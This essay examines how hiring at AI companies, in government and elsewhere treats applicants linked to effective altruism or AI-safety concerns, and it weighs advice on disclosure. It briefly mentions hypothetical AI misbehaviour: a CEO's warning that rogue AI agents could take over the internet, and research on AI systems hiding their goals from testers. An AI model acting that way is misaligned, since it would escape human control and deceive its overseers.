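*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) drew on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI progress could become explosive. Still, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. An applicant who raises this worry at a frontier company is therefore unlikely to shock her interviewer.

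AI companies do employ people who worry publicly about AI. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Companies also do a growing share of all safety research and need people for it. In September 2026, Sam Altman cited the amount of safety work OpenAI had to do as a reason not to go public that year. Collin Burns apparently lost his federal post because of his job at Anthropic, but AI companies regard such a job as a strong credential.

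Zershaaneh Qureshi calls "doomer" Silicon Valley's lowest-status label in a summary of a podcast conversation with Jasmine Sun, recorded in June 2026. Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record and goes to their parties, says people in the industry see technological progress as the source of nearly everything good. They therefore picture a doomer as a pessimist who would have kept everyone on the farm and stopped the Industrial Revolution. Status goes instead to founders who make outrageous promises. The start-up Mechanize talks of automating all human labour, and another, Cluely, has used the slogan "Cheat on everything".

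Sun thinks the stigma's main effect is on the career choices of impressionable young people, which matter a great deal because talent is so scarce. If caution looks uncool, some of them will build more powerful models instead. Counting rejected applicants would not reveal that harm. The boom in MATS applications is some evidence against this view, though applications might have risen even faster without the sneering. Technical safety research seems better protected from the stigma than other kinds of caution, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. If so, a researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour has less to fear from the "doomer" label than a colleague who wants to slow the whole industry down.

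She may have more trouble publishing her findings. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most of the comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigour, and he said this influenced which projects people would take on. The review covered research in general, but a former researcher said the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for discussion of its downsides.

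This is anonymous testimony about one company, and the article includes no reply from OpenAI. The account is still plausible, because any company has reasons to vet what its staff publish, and the former employee withheld his name for fear of professional retaliation. If he is right, a safety researcher's career can suffer even if nobody dislikes her beliefs, because unpublished work does little for her next application, particularly to a university.

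Then the heads of AI companies began to say in public much of what cautious staff had been saying. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must pace the development of their models. He warned that rogue AI agents might take over the internet, perhaps within six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) covers the next nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, said the essay pointed in the right direction. A junior researcher who had predicted the same takeover in June might have been called a "doomer".

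Seniority explains much of the difference. A communications team is unlikely to delay its own chief executive's post, and nobody can dismiss Musk as someone who has never built anything. The chief executives may also have had commercial motives. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and David Sacks called on OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily or be exposed as seeking "regulatory capture".

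They were not the first to speak. Four days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had announced that he was leaving and had written of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Company employees had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Their request for pacing tools was far milder than Coxon's accusation, and signing is safer when the chief scientist has signed too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A public list of names is a good way to show colleagues how concerned others are, if they have been underestimating it.

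The association can hurt even a chief executive. Later in September, a memo by a Trump political adviser from outside the White House circulated inside it, Axios reported. The memo placed Amodei among the founders of the EA movement. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". Trump's allies picked Amodei as the face of "doomerism", but his opinion about pacing can't be what set him apart, because Altman, Hassabis and Musk had endorsed the same call for a slower pace. Sources gave his politics as one reason, and he had already fallen out with the administration.

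Anthropic's leaders have kept their distance from EA for some time. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said of the term in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and the philosopher Amanda Askell, an early employee, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". The label also has critics in the industry who don't support Trump. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Axios that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". An applicant to a start-up with such an investor has some reason to worry about listing an EA fellowship on her CV, though nobody knows how often investors look at applicants' ties to EA.

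### Employers with no stake in the argument

Most jobs are not at AI companies, and most employers have never heard of any of this. National polling is a poor guide to opinion in a frontier lab, but it is more useful for a hospital or an insurer. Rethink Priorities' figures from early 2025 imply that between 1 in 500 and 1 in 180 American adults both knew what effective altruism was and disliked it. If a different randomly chosen adult read each of thirty applications, the chance that at least one of them fell into that group would be roughly 6% to 16%. That reader would still have to notice the applicant's tie and care enough to act on it.

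Hiring managers are probably better educated than the average adult, and so more likely to know of EA. The figures predate September 2026, when the administration described EA on national television as a dangerous ideology. Awareness has probably risen since then, and many people will have first heard of EA from its enemies. Even so, a manager who sees that a graduate ran a student society concerned with charity will most likely take it as a sign of energy.

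A tie to AI safety without the EA name should be even easier to explain. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted AI development to slow but not stop, so an applicant who has worked on making AI safer is close to ordinary opinion. The tie may be harder to explain at technology companies whose business depends on enthusiasm for AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have been trying to promote a more positive message about AI, and managers at such companies are much more likely to know what a "doomer" is.

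## Advice on what to disclose and how to word it

Someone who once ran an EA student group or held a grant from Coefficient Giving has to decide what to put on her CV before she knows who will read it. Most published advice comes from people in or near the movement, much of it on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Nearly all of it predates the campaign of September 2026. The advisers mostly imagined an employer who had never heard of EA or vaguely connected it with FTX, and did not consider one who answers to an administration that treats the movement as an enemy.

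### The case for a low profile

One policy worker, a former civil servant, wrote on the EA Forum that they had spent most of their career avoiding any permanent record of EA ties. They told only people they trusted, and at times they deliberately distanced themselves from the movement. This caution kept their options open, including a run for office. They had since decided to be more open, because most people they met had either never heard of EA or didn't mind it. But they had also taken a job at an EA-aligned organisation, so they had less to hide. Their career therefore supports early caution more than their change of mind suggests. The post doesn't mention the September campaign, and its remark that the risks "seem more manageable now" is probably out of date for anyone seeking a federal job.

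When a student asked in an online thread whether to list an EA university group on a CV, most of the advice differed from that of an anonymous user who claimed to work in US policy. Other people said yes, but this user said probably not for a US policy job, though it depended on the part of government. Another user objected that nobody could check this person's background and that the comment gave no reasons. The objection is fair, although someone hiding such a tie in Washington could hardly have signed the comment. The advice deserves a little weight because the commenter may have relevant experience.

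*The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with roots in EA, warns more generally that people in policy can limit their later options by becoming too closely associated with one party or set of issues, for example through a job or a political donation. The guide, which also predates the campaign, adds that this is often worth it. It doesn't single out EA, but its warning now applies rather well. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left. A hiring official in a Republican administration might view an EA fellowship much like a donation to the other party.

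The same guide recommends the Horizon fellowship, whose funding has drawn much scrutiny, as a quick way into government. The two pieces of advice are compatible, since a fellowship can be worth the tie that comes with it, but they show how hard it is to specialise in AI policy without having any such ties on one's record.

One EA Forum commenter favors silence about affiliation for reasons that have little to do with careers. They think EA's ideas spread best without a brand, because a named group gives critics a target and makes listeners decide whether the speaker is on their side. A charity director, for example, might welcome advice to compare costs per life saved, then reject it once she learns that it comes from effective altruists. The commenter would rather say that a particular book changed their mind than call themselves an EA. Before the campaign, they also thought that most openly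 affiliated people ran no great career risk.

### The case for openness

Alix Pham, who organised events for EA Switzerland, instead argues for openness in *On Owning Our EA Affiliation* (2024). She objects mainly that people who benefit from the movement but hide their ties to it are free riders. EA gets no credit for the good they do, but when someone linked to EA does something terrible, people look for the connection. If enough people stay quiet, the public hears about the movement only through its scandals, and the tie becomes more damaging for everyone who has one. Pham compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by hiding, although all of them would do better if nobody hid.

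Pham is frank about the drawbacks of openness. Speakers turned down her events for fear of bad publicity, and one offered to come if the event had a different name. An employer once rejected her partly because of her EA tie. A reader pointed out that this seemed to undercut her thesis, and it does undercut part of it. Her free-rider argument is compatible with openness hurting the individual, but she also says that openness is good for people's careers, and her own rejection is evidence against that.

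Her best evidence for the career claim concerns an AI governance organisation that had always been open about its founders' EA ties and its Open Philanthropy funding. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, she expected to hear that people trusted the organisation less, but its leaders told her that contacts outside EA had come to them for help understanding what had happened. This is encouraging, but it is one organisation's account of its own reputation, and contacts who did lose trust may have stopped calling. Losing a few contacts would also do less harm to an organisation with a sympathetic funder than losing a job offer would do to a graduate who has only one.

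Several replies to Pham were about who should have to make sacrifices for EA's reputation. One commenter disliked asking ordinary members to sacrifice their careers over the conduct of people like Sam Bankman-Fried, and doubted that someone who gives away a tenth of their income is a free rider. Another wanted data before making the sacrifice, because scandal might already have ruined EA's name permanently. Pham's case probably depends on whether more openness would repair that reputation, since otherwise the sacrifice would achieve nothing.

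A 2020 survey of people in the effective altruism (EA) movement provides a little data. The most common answer was that EA had not affected their reputation. More people reported mostly good effects than mostly bad ones, and a larger group reported a mixture. The survey predates the collapse of FTX, and, as another commenter noted, people can't count opportunities they were never offered.

A development economist sometimes doesn't mention that she is an EA because it would give people the wrong idea of her, not because she is afraid. When she tells other development economists, they correctly infer that she cares about cost-effectiveness. Strangers in the San Francisco Bay Area would infer that she worries about AI, which she doesn't, so she leaves it out.

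### Speaking plainly about the danger

Pham's advice concerns a movement, and someone could follow it without mentioning extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) addresses extinction directly in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025). He thinks people who fear that AI will kill everyone should say so, even if they work in policy. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a person who sounds ashamed of the belief teaches them to find it shameful.

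He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might begin to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

Soares also cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Soares acknowledges that most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, and that no member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public.

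The last of these results may be the most informative for someone worried about her career, because these politicians apparently agreed with much of the book and still thought it unwise to be seen agreeing. The endorsements show that senior people can respond well to blunt talk from two established authors, which many in Washington had doubted, but a 25-year-old legislative aide might not get the same reception. Soares also works at an organisation where fear of extinction doesn't hurt a person's chances of promotion.

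Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought a slightly milder one might have survived. Soares thought the mildness was the problem, because people who really expected everyone to die would not ask for annual paperwork, and listeners can tell when a request doesn't match the belief behind it. He admits that the episode fits both views. The friend later found the book's endorsements surprising, but noted that courage might not have worked in 2023 even though it did in 2025.

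One sympathetic reader agreed that nobody should sound ashamed of a belief, but thought it a mistake to treat the belief as obvious to an audience that doesn't find it so. Another wanted to go much further and denounce people at AI companies as evil. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that this would not make him want to talk to them. Soares himself distinguishes courage about what one says from an arrogant tone. An applicant can tell an interviewer at an AI company that she thinks the technology might kill everyone without calling him evil for building it.

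Soares's advice has held up better than Pham's. By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, so an applicant who talks about losing control of AI may be repeating what her interviewer's boss has posted. The "EA" label, however, has become less acceptable. Forlini reports that Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to try to force the military into submission. *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, an EA Forum post about the campaign, calls it far worse than any crisis the movement has faced, including FTX, and asks whether anyone plans to respond. In one discussion of such attacks, a commenter suggested that the best defenders would be fair-minded outsiders who already know some effective altruists. If so, that supports Pham's advice, since outsiders can only recognize effective altruists who are open about it.

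### How distancing can fail

Anthropic's leaders have tried the opposite of Pham's advice. In a 2025 Wired article, Daniela Amodei declined the EA label, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and called the term a bit outdated. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), an EA Forum post, compares her remarks with her family's ties to EA. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Her brother Dario was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate at least a tenth of one's income, and once shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano.

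The critic objected that the Amodeis seemed to deny ties anyone could look up, not that they rejected the label, and thought this made the company harder to trust when more was at stake. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an EA agreed that the quotations were misleading on their own, but thought almost anyone would look bad if a journalist picked out their worst lines. Others have suggested an honest reason for keeping a distance, which is that many effective altruists think nobody should be building what Anthropic builds.

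Whatever the motive, the label stuck. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 called the family's EA connections "The Anthropic knot". In November, a photo caption in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) described Dario Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days "although he now denies any link".

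Nobody can know how critics would have treated Anthropic if it had been more candid. Candour might have made things worse, since a political adviser looking for a target would surely have used an open embrace of effective altruism against the company. Still, the disavowals annoyed people who were inclined to like Anthropic and did not visibly protect it from its critics.

Daniela Amodei gave a better answer in a later interview, comparing herself to someone who shares some of a party's political ideology without being a member. Another EA Forum writer had drafted similar answers for her. In one, she would say that she was involved in EA projects for several years and still sympathizes with the core ideas, but sees her current work as separate. The writer reasoned that anyone who asks about EA probably knows part of the answer already, so a flat denial would fool nobody.

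### Choosing the words

Pham deliberately wrote "affiliation" rather than "identity". Saying "I have been influenced by effective altruism" is usually more accurate and safer than saying "I am an EA", which may lead listeners to assume the speaker holds every opinion they have heard from effective altruists. One commenter readily credited the movement with shaping his values but found the label arrogant because it seemed to imply that he was more effective and more altruistic than other people. Softer wording doesn't suit everyone, though. The formerly secretive policy worker rejected the suggestion "moderately EA" because they care about shrimp welfare and are not a moderate.

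One commenter preferred to say that they are in the movement, that this means asking what would do the most good, and that they don't endorse everything done in its name. That explanation works in a conversation over lunch, but a CV has no room for it. Another commenter noted that job interviews and cover letters are often one-off encounters in which a false first impression never gets corrected.

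"Doom" is as vague a word as "doomer", so an applicant should avoid it when she describes her own work. She could instead say, "I study whether AI systems can hide their goals from the people testing them", which gives an interviewer a specific problem to ask about. But as Soares's dinner shows, a specific answer can also mislead. An applicant who works on nuclear misuse should say so, but one who mainly fears extinction and mentions only nuclear misuse is presenting a smaller worry as her real one, and may seem evasive.

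Describing the work usually tells an employer more than naming the movement. For an employer who has never heard of EA, "Ran weekly seminars for forty students" is better than "EA organiser", and it can appear beside the group's real name. "AI safety" used to be the neutral alternative to "EA", but it has been less neutral in Washington since the September campaign. Rewording won't disguise an employer or funder that reporters already know about.

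Nobody appears to have tested any of these wordings on people who hire. The book endorsements come closest to a test, but Soares had no timid version of the book for comparison.

### Leaving something out and giving a false answer

Employers expect a CV to be selective, so a candidate who omits a student society, a conference or an old forum account deceives nobody. Leaving out a two-year job is riskier because an interviewer will ask about the gap. Changing the name of an employer or inventing another source for a grant is lying. One commenter on Pham's post explained the distinction well when he said that he tries to be truthful with everyone but feels obliged to volunteer information only to allies.

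Direct questions remove most of a candidate's freedom to choose what to disclose. If an interviewer asks whether she has worked with EA organisations and she has, "no" is a false answer even if she has never called herself an EA. She can decline to discuss her philosophy, or say what she did and where she disagrees. Disclosure is also sometimes mandatory, as when a journal or think tank requires authors to declare who paid for their research.

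The rules for official forms are stricter still. Under US law, knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime, and this covers leaving out a job when a form asks for all of them. The standard questionnaire for a security clearance asks for about ten years of employment. It doesn't ask about effective altruism, so applicants need not volunteer that they are effective altruists. But 80,000 Hours notes that most White House roles and many agency roles need a clearance, and investigators may treat a concealed employer as a sign of dishonesty even when the employer would have caused no trouble. Someone unsure what a question covers should ask the agency or a lawyer.

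### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a candidate is deciding whether to mention an EA fellowship that she may properly leave out. Let *q* be the chance that the person deciding minds the tie, *L* her loss if so, and *B* her gain from openness if not. Let *d* be the chance that the decider finds the tie after she has omitted it, and *T* the further loss of trust when that happens. Measured against a case in which the tie never comes up, her expected results are:

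- disclosure: (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*
- omission: −*d*(*qL* + *T*)

With the made-up values *q* = 0.3, *L* = 10, *B* = 1 and *T* = 5, disclosure yields 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 and omission yields −8*d*, so disclosure is better once *d* exceeds about 0.29. If the decider is much less likely to mind, with *q* = 0.05, disclosure yields +0.45. Omission can never yield more than zero, so in that case she should mention the fellowship no matter how well hidden it is.

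The result depends heavily on *T*. An employer who discovers an unlisted reading group may not mind much. If *T* is 1 and *q* is again 0.3, disclosure is the better choice only when *d* exceeds about 0.58. An omitted job would damage trust far more and is much easier to discover.

Much of the conflicting advice fits this model. For Daniela Amodei, *d* is close to 1, so distancing had little chance of working. For the student who has been in a few reading groups, *d* may be close to zero, and *q* may be high if she wants a federal job. The September campaign has probably raised both numbers, since more officials now dislike EA and more people are searching for it. A higher *q* favours silence, but a higher *d* favours disclosure, so the campaign doesn't necessarily make hiding the better choice.

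The model uses the same *d* for every employer, but a hostile one will probably search harder, so omission looks safer than it is. The model also counts every rejection as a loss, although a candidate may be better off without a boss who would have resented her. It leaves out Pham's point that each hidden tie makes colleagues with visible ties more exposed. It also leaves out how years of watching one's words affect a person's candour, which seems to have been part of what the policy worker had grown tired of.
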